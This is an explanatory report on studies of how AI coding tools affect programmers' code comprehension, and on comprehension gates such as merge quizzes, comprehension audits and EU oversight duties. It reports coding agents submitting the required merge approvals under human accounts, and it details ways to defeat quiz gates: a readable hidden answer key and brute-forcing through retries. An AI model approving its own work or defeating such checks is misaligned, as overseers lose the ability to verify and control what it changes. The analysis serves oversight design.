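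### Finding errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 people, from undergraduates to professional developers, three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. Each person solved one task without AI, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The experimenter then planted errors in both of the person's solutions and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the person to find them. Participants hadn't known they would have to do this.

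| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found errors that people said they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People who had prompted an AI for code understood it better than code they had never seen, but less well than code they had written themselves. The difference in understanding between self-written and AI-produced code was only just statistically significant. Using the AI saved people about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to their search for errors. However, they also missed more errors, which can have serious consequences.

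Participants did not use the time they saved to check the AI's code more thoroughly. In screen recordings, 27 of them ran the supplied tests on AI-produced code and 25 ran them on code they had written themselves. One said of the generated solution, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

Each task involved only one short method, so remembering the code was a large part of understanding it. The AI, a version of Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode turned off, was weak by current standards. In the researchers' trials, it failed one of the tasks on all ten first attempts. Participants therefore often had to work on what it produced. With a stronger model, they might have less to do and so learn less, or the model might write code closer to what they expect.

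### Recognising and extending a website

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) used a larger task. It gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements.

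The students then answered twelve questions about their own code, seeing only the pieces quoted in the questions.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

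The agent group did little better than chance at recognising its own code. This is the largest difference between the groups, but it may matter least, because people can forget how they wrote something and still understand it. The 23-point gap on what the code was for is better evidence that the agent group understood less. The two groups did equally well on the last set of questions, which asked them to predict what the system would do. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, though both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

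Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group scored about four percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a statistical model of the results, the group's better starting code raised its score by about 18 points and its weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20, while six points in its favour remained unexplained. The researchers assigned students to tools at random but not to levels of comprehension, so the 20 points may partly reflect other differences between students.

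Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The chatbot group also used AI, so the experiment doesn't show how either tool compares with using no AI.

A newsletter article, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, summarises a further experiment in which 69 people did one task with AI and another without. They completed much more of the work with AI, but their odds of correctly answering a question about their own code were about 40 per cent lower. The drop was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why they had implemented something a particular way. If the model made that choice, its user may never have had a reason to remember. In that case, nobody can record the reason later, so the team acquires intent debt as well as cognitive debt.

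### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied knowledge that people could carry over to their next project. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a *library* (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The engineers used Trio to build two features, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a quiz. Osmani reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, the group without AI averaged 67 per cent, and both groups took about the same time on the task.

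The widest gap was on questions about debugging. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the engineers without AI ran into three times as many errors during the task. Fixing those errors probably taught them how Trio programs fail. Five of Oertel's participants likewise said their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look for the planted ones.

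Anthropic, which published the research and sells a coding agent, says participants knew a quiz would follow. In the offloading experiments, knowing about the test nearly removed the loss, but in this study a substantial gap remained, possibly because understanding a library takes more work than remembering items, and people with a task to finish may not do that work. The quiz came right after a single session, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice.

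### Why some studies find no difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing web application, first without and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed more tests. Their scores on questions about the application averaged 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it, not a significant difference. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) also found no major difference in comprehension between people working with and without AI on an unfamiliar application. But according to Oertel and colleagues, participants in that study who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it.

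| Study | People | Comparison | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 engineers | AI or no AI | A new library | 50% against 67% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | Agent or limited chatbot | Their own code | About 67% against 84%, averaging the four question types |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 students, academics and developers | Each person with and without AI | Errors planted in their own code | 80% against 88.5% |
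| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Each person without, then with, AI | An existing application | 48% against 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 people | AI or no AI | An existing application | No major difference |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. A rough calculation from the spread of scores in Qiao's experiment suggests that Copilot's true effect could plausibly range from a loss of two points out of 15 to a gain of one. Two points is 13 per cent of the marks, close to the loss in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. The students had also worked on the application for half an hour before using Copilot, which should have raised their second score and may have hidden a loss.

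The choice of test probably matters too. Qiao's application had 3,818 lines of code, and each feature required about 80 more. Writing those 80 lines by hand teaches a person about the parts of the application they affect, but someone else wrote most of the application whether or not the person uses AI. In Balepur's and Oertel's experiments, the questions covered code that one group had written and the other had mostly received from AI. If people come to understand code by writing it, the effect should be largest in those experiments. But no experiment has given a large group both kinds of test, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

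### Working habits and understanding

People who use the same tool can understand the result very differently. According to Osmani, developers who had the AI write the code scored below 40 per cent on comprehension tests, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65 per cent. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the highest average, 86 per cent, came from only two people, who generated code first and then asked questions about it.

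Qiao and colleagues divided their 15 participants by comprehension score. While using Copilot, the eight higher scorers switched from writing code to inspecting it about 11 times, and the seven lower scorers about twice. The lower scorers spent 24 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8 per cent for the higher scorers. In Oertel's experiment, people took longer to find errors if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts or kept more of the AI's code.

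These findings do not show that any habit causes better understanding. Balepur's students who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt averaged 62. But the first group had also done better on a web programming quiz before they started, averaging 71 per cent against 60. People who already understand the code may also find it easier to inspect or describe in technical terms, so the understanding may lead to the habit.

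Anthropic lists asking for explanations among the habits of engineers who learned more, but the six students in Balepur's agent group who asked for an explanation averaged only 64 per cent. They may have asked because they were lost, so these correlations don't show whether a habit helps. Researchers would have to assign people to the habit at random to find out.

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's question-and-answer mode with its agent mode among 24 developers. Agent mode cut average completion time by 62 per cent but did not significantly improve correctness, and developers shifted from actively collaborating with the AI to passively supervising it.

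People can judge, to some extent, how well they understand work they have delegated. In Oertel's experiment, those who rated their understanding of their code higher found errors faster. In Balepur's, self-ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Students who had used the agent reported weaker understanding than those who had used the chatbot, yet preferred the agent.

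### Does anybody need to understand code that works?

Some programmers don't read the code that AI writes for them. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term *vibe coding* in February 2025 for working with AI in a way that lets the programmer "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for people who judge code by running it instead of reading it. It describes one developer, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred agents on a single project without reading what they wrote.

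Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) present a more careful version of this view in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a study of people who build coding agents. In what they call *regenerative software*, a team keeps the specification, tests and supporting infrastructure, and has AI rebuild the program when needed. People then have to understand what the software should do but not how the current version does it. Programmers already rely on *compilers*, which translate their code into machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. Kieras and Bovair made a similar point about the telephone.

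Osmani replies that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of, such as an item on a screen turning completely transparent when dragged. He also argues that a specification never settles everything, so two engineers who follow the same one will produce programs that behave differently. A specification detailed enough to prevent this would be more or less the program itself.

If nobody put the nine o'clock limit in the website's specification, a regenerated site could pass every test and still accept a booking for ten, leaving a customer outside a locked building. A compiler wouldn't cause this problem, because the code it translates already contains the limit. The tests may also be unreliable. Lyu and colleagues found that teams can end up treating tests as the standard of correctness simply because they exist.

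People most need to understand delegated work when something goes wrong. If the live site starts losing bookings, the tests have presumably passed, so somebody has to work out what the tests missed and decide whether to restore an earlier version. That person has to take over at the hardest moment with little practice, an irony Bainbridge described. Another agent may well find the fault faster than a person could, but someone still has to judge whether its diagnosis is right.

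The evidence over longer periods is indirect. Qiao and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of software projects that adopted an AI coding tool. The gains in speed lasted two months, but the code stayed more complex. This fits the argument from maintenance, although the study didn't measure how well anyone understood the code.

The experiments don't settle the dispute either, because the tests allowed people no AI at all or, in the website extension, only a limited chatbot. They show how weaker understanding hurts people's performance when the agent is unavailable, but a defender of regenerative software can answer that it will be available. To test whether understanding still matters in that case, researchers would need teams to maintain similar systems with agents for months, with some teams understanding the code well and others hardly at all.

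Eleven of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed were more comfortable delegating code to AI when it was simple, non-critical or easy to check. This is a sensible rule for a script that someone will delete tomorrow, but it is harder to apply to code that stays in use, because a booking rule that seems trivial today may later determine who gets a hospital appointment.

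## What is a comprehension gate, and how is one built?

A *comprehension gate* is a point that something may not pass until a responsible person has shown that they understand it. For example, a hospital could refuse to change its booking rule until somebody on the software team has explained what the change does.

An approval prompt can hold up the same change, but it requires only consent. Suppose a coding agent displays "Run this command on the database?" and the user clicks "yes". The click shows that the user agreed, but not that they knew which records the command would delete. With a comprehension gate, the command would not run until the user correctly answered which records it affects and whether anyone could restore them. A system may need both, because a user who can explain what a deletion will do may still not want it.

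The term "comprehension gate" is recent and comes largely from software practice. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) uses it for practices that make developers show they understand AI-generated code before they accept or merge it. The paper reviews 76 sources on how programmers lose their understanding of software that AI helps them write. Of these, 58 were articles by practitioners, 11 came from companies or vendors, and only five were research preprints. The review shows that people recommend comprehension gates, but it did not count how often teams use them.

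The practice is much older than the term. Gates differ mainly in what they hold back, which can be use of a whole system, a single action, a change to a program, or continued development of a product.

### Licences and other gates on using a system

Nuclear reactor operators in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Candidates take a written examination and an operating test, in which examiners watch them handle faults in a simulator and question them about the plant. The licence covers only a particular plant, and operators must keep passing tests to retain it.

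Airline pilots face a similar gate. In the United States, a pilot needs a *type rating* to fly a particular airliner, and earns it by passing a test that includes oral questions and flying. But a test covers only what its designers know to include. For instance, Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual, so an examiner working from that manual could not have asked about it.

Drivers usually don't have to take such a test on the automation in a new car. A manufacturer could lock hands-free driving until the driver answers a few questions, such as how the cruise control will respond to a stationary car ahead when the driver's car is travelling at 70 miles an hour. To ask that about BlueCruise, Ford would have had to disclose the 65-mile-an-hour limit missing from its manual, so the gate could have informed drivers even if it tested their understanding poorly.

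In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite nuclear and pilot examinations as precedents for their own gate. But they note that the principles of a reactor are well understood, whereas even the developers of an advanced AI model can't fully explain its behaviour. An examiner therefore has to decide which questions about the model are fair to ask.

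### Read-back and teach-back

When an air traffic controller clears an aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. This *read-back* catches a misheard number within seconds. But it is weak evidence of understanding, because people can repeat an instruction without knowing how to carry it out. The MD-88 captain who climbed past 5,000 feet could have read his clearance back correctly and still misunderstood what his autopilot would do.

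In *teach-back*, a doctor asks a patient to describe a proposed operation in their own words, then explains again anything the patient got wrong. A patient who says "you'll take out my gallbladder through small cuts, but you may have to make a bigger one" has shown more understanding than one who repeats the name of the procedure. Teach-back becomes a gate only if the doctor won't accept a signature on the consent form until the patient's explanation is right. A signature alone, like a click on "yes", doesn't show that the patient understood.

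### Gates on a code merge

When programmers finish a change, they ask to *merge* it into the shared version of the program. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, this request is called a *pull request*. A pull request is a convenient place for a gate because teams already pause there for tests and review.

The simplest gate is an explanation. Tavantzis and colleagues quote one practitioner's rule that developers should never release code they can't explain. Another source suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. A more demanding version requires the author to explain "the happy path, the failure modes, and why this approach was chosen" (the happy path is what the code does when nothing goes wrong). For the booking rule, the author would have to explain how the site refuses a late booking, what it does if its clock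 is wrong, and why the check is placed where it is in the program.

Developers can also rewrite the AI's code before using it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) draws on 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates during an eight-week project at Karlstad University in Sweden. One student said of some code taken from an AI, "I rewrote it and made sure I understood it before I used it." Ahmad calls this a comprehension gate, which stretches the term because the student judged their own understanding. A colleague could inspect the rewritten code, but that would not prove the student understood it, because a person can change names and layout without understanding the logic.

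Some other merge rules resemble comprehension gates but don't require authors to understand their code. Michels and colleagues describe a policy for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that requires a label on AI-assisted contributions and forbids AI agents from signing them off. This ensures that a person is responsible for the code. Amazon introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviewers and formal approval for changes to about 335 critical systems. Such a review becomes a comprehension gate only if the reviewers reject code that its author can't explain.

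Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a learning mode that leaves small but important parts of a program for the developer to write. The developer has to think about those parts, but may still accept the rest without reading it.

### A merge quiz from start to finish

Quizzes take less of colleagues' time than oral explanations. In *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, IslandBytes describes its Commit Comprehension Gate, which works on GitHub as follows.

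1. A developer opens a pull request, and the tool sends the changed code to Anthropic's language model Claude.
2. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions about the logic of the change.
3. The tool posts the questions as a comment and blocks the merge.
4. The developer answers in the comment thread. The tool checks who is answering, because only the author of the change can pass.
5. If all three answers are right, the tool unblocks the merge. Otherwise the developer can try again, as often as they like.
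6. If the developer changes the code again, the tool posts new questions.

For the booking rule, one question might ask what happens to a booking for exactly nine o'clock. The options could be that the site accepts it, refuses it, moves it to the next day or asks for confirmation. A developer who knows only that the site refuses late bookings can't answer without checking whether the code rejects times "after nine" or "nine or after".

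The tool checks answers against a stored answer key, so it needs Claude only to write the questions. IslandBytes puts the typical cost at 5 to 10 US cents per pull request. The answer key is in a hidden part of the comment, encoded but not encrypted, so a developer who looks for it can read the answers. Gater, another tool for GitHub, also generates quizzes for developers before a merge.

A developer can also guess, and if each question has four options, the chance of getting all three right is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. Unlimited retries greatly weaken this protection, because the questions stay the same until the code changes. A developer who learns only that an attempt failed can work through all 64 combinations. If the tool also shows which answers were wrong, the developer can keep the correct ones and change the others. After *k* attempts they will have tried up to *k* of the four options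 for each question, so their chance of having passed is (*k*/4)³.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing if told only "pass" or "fail" | Chance of passing if told which answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 42.2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 100% |
| 32 | 50% | 100% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% |

A designer could limit the number of attempts to, say, three and replace the questions after each failure. Someone guessing at random would then pass 4.6 per cent of the time. But many people can rule out silly options without reading the code. If a developer can eliminate two options per question, their chance of passing on the first attempt rises to 1 in 8.

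### Comprehension audits

An oral examination leaves less room for guessing, but a company can't examine everybody on every change. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors examine the people answerable for a sample of the work and can halt that work if those people don't understand it. Lin and colleagues had earlier proposed periodic tests of understanding without AI help, and Bodkin and colleagues add an auditing procedure, grades and consequences. They designed the audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, and cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. No company has yet tried the method.

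An audit examines a *contribution*, a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new set of training data. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is answerable for it, no matter how much of it AI did.

The auditors are technical experts who spend months inside the company following its projects. They have a budget for a certain number of audits. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or novel, or because there are signs that people have stopped paying attention to it.

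One such sign is a fall in reviewers' comments. Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI use and did not come from accounts submitting changes in bulk, both in early 2024 and between October 2025 and June 2026. But by June 2026, reviewers were writing only 46 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on those changes as in early 2024. On changes with detectable AI use, they were writing 36 per cent as many as that same early 2024 level. This suggests that formal review can continue while reviewers pay less attention to each line, but it doesn't prove that understanding fell. Regular contributors were also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have spent as long as before but had more lines to cover.

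The auditors read the code, plans and records before they tell the team. If they find good evidence of understanding, or the risk is low, they can write a short screening report instead of holding a meeting. They can't do this for randomly selected contributions, because skipping some of the meetings would bias the sample.

The team gets short notice of the audit meeting, so members can't study to make up for what they don't understand. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

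Nobody has to know everything, but for each important aspect of the work, at least one person responsible must be able to answer questions about it. If the person who understood a part has left the company, colleagues who still build on it get a limited time to learn it, such as two months for an important system.

The questions fall into three tiers.

| Understanding required | What it covers |
|---|---|
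| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The limited tier accounts for the difference between an AI model and a reactor by not requiring team members to explain anything about the model that the field as a whole can't explain.

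The grade for a contribution is pass, conditional pass or fail. A conditional pass is for gaps in understanding in less important areas, and comes with a deadline for closing them. A contribution fails if there is a single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important part of the work.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team has built a program that tests many versions of an AI model, ranks them and automatically passes the best to other teams. The team lead describes the design well. An auditor asks what happens if a test run ends early, and the lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague then finds the relevant code, which instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished version could therefore rank above a finished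 one, and nobody in the meeting knows whether this has happened. The contribution fails, although every change had passed its tests and been reviewed.

In the other case, an engineer gets an odd benchmark result, runs the test again and reports only the second run. He can list three possible causes and explain why he didn't investigate them further. When the auditor presses him, he admits he can't justify leaving out the first run. He passes, with recommendations, because the auditor is grading his understanding, not the quality of his research. That distinction gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but it means a company needs another check to stop a release based on poor analysis. The distinction may also be hard to apply, since other auditors might conclude that an engineer who can't justify his analysis didn't understand it.

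**The pause.** After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use. The restrictions end when the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. If the meeting doesn't take place on time, the same restrictions apply until it does, so a team can't avoid an audit by being too busy. The consequences apply to the work and the organisation, and individuals should not face discipline or worse performance reviews for what they didn't know.

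**Appeal.** The team or its managers can appeal to the review board that oversees the auditors. The board may order a new audit, but Bodkin and colleagues want it to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a second meeting would give the team more time to study. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

External auditors would need extensive access to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to admitting independent evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

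### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors choose *n* contributions at random. Each one passes with probability 1 − *f*. If the results are independent, all *n* pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the auditors find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For this to be at least *p*, (1 − *f*)ⁿ must be no greater than 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) ≤ ln(1 − *p*). Because ln(1 − *f*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

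*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up to a whole number.

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that does, *n* is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.008, which rounds up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give the same number and describe it as a modest budget for three months.

This calculation assumes that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If it catches only 60 per cent of real gaps, a 25 per cent rate of gaps produces failures in only 15 per cent of audits (0.25 × 0.6). The auditors then need 29 audits (ln(0.01) / ln(0.85) = 28.3, rounded up) for a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If they carry out only 17, that chance drops from 99 to about 94 per cent. The table gives the number of audits needed for a 99 per cent chance at three rates.

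| Contributions with a real gap | If audits catch every gap | If audits catch 60% of gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 17 | 29 |

Finding rare gaps through random audits therefore takes many audits, which is why Bodkin and colleagues also want auditors to follow up warning signs. Finding one failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. If only 5 per cent of a company's contributions would fail, 17 perfect audits would still have a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the sample includes several contributions from the same team, their results will probably be similar, so they provide less information than the formula assumes.

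Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a trial of at least 22 audits, which would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if 10 per cent of contributions would fail. They estimate that the trial would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, but only 150 hours from the company's staff, not counting the work of getting the auditors started.

### What European law asks overseers to understand

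Companies can adopt audits voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act already includes a legal duty concerning what overseers understand. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should involve. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so.

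Article 14 of the Act covers both requirements for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers must supply a system so that the people who oversee it can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

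These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used in recruitment and education, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, the delay is 16 months for the Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028.

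Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to understand the system, but it doesn't require anyone to check that they do. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't require a test either. A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in head scans might therefore meet its duty with clear documentation and a training course, without asking its radiologists which kinds of bleeding the system tends to miss. The hospital could choose to ask them that question and withhold access from anyone who couldn't answer.

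The article does put a gate on one action. If a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or another physical characteristic, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate. The two people don't have to show that they understand how the system produces false matches.

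## Do comprehension gates work?

At least one randomised trial has tested a comprehension gate on AI-written code, and the gate appeared to help. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) recruited 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a toolkit for building web pages. Each had up to 90 minutes to build a course-enrolment website.

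The participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group wrote the code by hand, and another used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third used the same model, but a plugin blocked the AI's code until the participant had explained its logic and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page tracks. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5. It passed those scoring 3 or more, which required explaining cause and effect, and responded to weaker ones with guiding questions.

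The experimenter then switched off the AI for everyone and planted a fault in each website. The page now showed a course as added before the server confirmed it, so the course could vanish when the user refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find and repair the fault.

| | By hand | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished website | 65% | 92% | 89% |
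| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate added about 16 minutes and raised the repair rate from 23 to 62 per cent. The groups were small, so a rough calculation gives a wide range for the true gain, from 14 to 63 percentage points. The trial randomly assigned who had to explain the code, which avoids the main weakness of the studies of working habits.

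However, the gate may have given people a hint, because its questions were always about state updates and the planted fault was in a state update. Of the people in the gated group who repaired the fault, 64 per cent said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. Sankaranarayanan treats this as support for the gate, but people would say the same if the questions had only pointed them to the right part of the program. A fault in the code that detects timetable clashes would have been a fairer test.

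Extra time is another possible explanation. The gated group spent 36 minutes working on or thinking about the code, compared with 19 minutes for the ungated AI group, and Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that slowing people down may have helped by itself. The participants were novices, and they attempted the repair immediately and without AI. Experienced programmers might gain less from the same interruptions.

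The closest experiment to a test of comprehension gates for agent actions is Yan's comparison of ways to approve what an assistant does. Participants only had to allow or refuse each action, so the experiment tested consent and can't show whether a test of understanding would have stopped more unwanted actions.

### Evidence from related practices

A *cognitive forcing function* makes a person think when they might otherwise accept the first answer, for instance by asking for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

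Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested forcing functions in a controlled experiment with 199 people in 2021. Later papers report that the functions reduced over-reliance on AI advice, but that stricter versions made better decisions more likely while being less usable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the effects varied between people and that the experiment dealt with single suggestions, whereas an agent may change many files after a long series of steps. Forcing functions also differ from gates because a person who thinks badly can usually still proceed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that interruptions can change how people use AI advice, but provides little evidence about whether passing a test shows understanding.

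Universities have more experience of questioning people about their own code. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students on an operating systems course. Students could use AI to write their programs. Each then had 16 minutes to answer three typed questions about particular lines, and the difficulty of each question depended on the previous answer. A separate model graded the transcript.

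The examination score barely correlated with the quality of the student's code (−0.07) but correlated moderately with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42). So the examination measured something that the code alone did not reveal, which may have been understanding of the program or a general ability to reason and write under time pressure. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the examination grades with those of human examiners, and they set out to show that the system was feasible, not that it improved learning.

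The AI examiner's models cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average, or less than $750 for all 546 sittings. By comparison, Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral examinations each. Students were sceptical of the AI examiner at first but rated it more favourably after two sittings.

Teach-back in medicine and read-back in air traffic control are further from the case of AI-written code. A doctor who uses teach-back can recognize a correct answer, but there may be no expert who can do that for AI-written code. Even if read-back caught every misheard altitude, that wouldn't show that gates detect a false mental model.

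### How a gate can fail

A gate that tests recall can let through people who don't understand and hold up people who do. Everyone in Kieras and Bovair's model group passed a quiz on their device, yet most mishandled a fault. Requiring students to recognise their own code would have blocked many in Balepur's agent group, although that group predicted the effects of changes as well as the other group did.

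The remedy is to ask for predictions. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how people read code with AI help, used four questions per task, including ones about what the code would do when run and how to maintain it. Participants could still see the code but had only two to three minutes to answer all four, which discouraged them from putting off their reading until the quiz. Good prediction questions are harder to write than questions about names, and with a tight time limit, careful but slow readers may fail.

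Another AI can also supply the answers. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents used the same accounts as people. An agent submitted the required approval for 71 merges into the main program, and the platform recorded each one exactly as it would have recorded a person's. A merge quiz that identifies people only by their accounts has the same weakness. Sarne's students took their exams in a recorded room, which makes cheating harder but is impractical for a developer who merges code several times a day. A company could instead require a separate login that agents can't use. This would stop an agent from answering by itself, but a developer could still copy its answers.

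Even honest people may stop paying attention if a gate appears too often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. A quiz is harder to dismiss, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a box where they must give a reason. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, participants encountered the gate between six and seven times on average, too few to show whether it would still work after several months.

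The obvious countermeasure is to use the gate less often. In that trial it took a median of 14.2 minutes, or about two minutes per encounter. A developer who accepted 30 pieces of AI code a day would spend more than an hour explaining them, but only about six minutes if the gate covered one in ten. Developers seem willing to accept some interruptions of this kind. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 per cent wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But somebody has to decide which code is critical, and if they misjudge it, the gate will be missing where it was needed.

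A developer who passes today may have an outdated mental model next month, after colleagues or agents have changed other parts of the program. IslandBytes's merge quiz includes new questions when the author revises a change, but not when somebody else later alters the code around it. A company could retest the people responsible after every major update, but this would take more of their time.

A less demanding approach is to keep explanations up to date. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype for making guided tours of a program that connect users' needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI tools help find parts of a tour that may be out of date, while people decide what matters and write the explanation. Storey leaves this work to people because doing it helps them understand the program. However, a busy team may neglect this work, and an accurate tour doesn't ensure that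 anyone has followed it recently.

Sometimes the quiz itself is wrong. Suppose a model writes three questions per change and marks a wrong answer as correct in 5 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, about 14 per cent of quizzes (1 − 0.95³), or one in seven, will contain at least one such error. A developer who understands the code perfectly can't pass those quizzes without choosing a false answer. Unlimited retries would let them through eventually, but might also teach them something untrue about their program.

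The gate can check the answer to a prediction question by running the code. To check what the website does with a booking for exactly nine o'clock, the gate would submit one to a test copy. This requires a safe test environment and can't show why the team chose nine. In Sarne's system, staff reviewed the topics before the questions were written and removed those that were unfair or that students could answer from the assignment instructions alone. Students could complain if the system showed them someone else's code. Such checks take staff time, and people could contest a question just to delay or avoid answering it.

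Open-ended answers avoid faulty answer keys but need a reliable grader. Sarne and colleagues describe another university's system in which several models graded the same oral examinations. Even after the models had consulted one another, only 29 per cent of their ratings matched exactly and about 60 per cent were within one point of each other.

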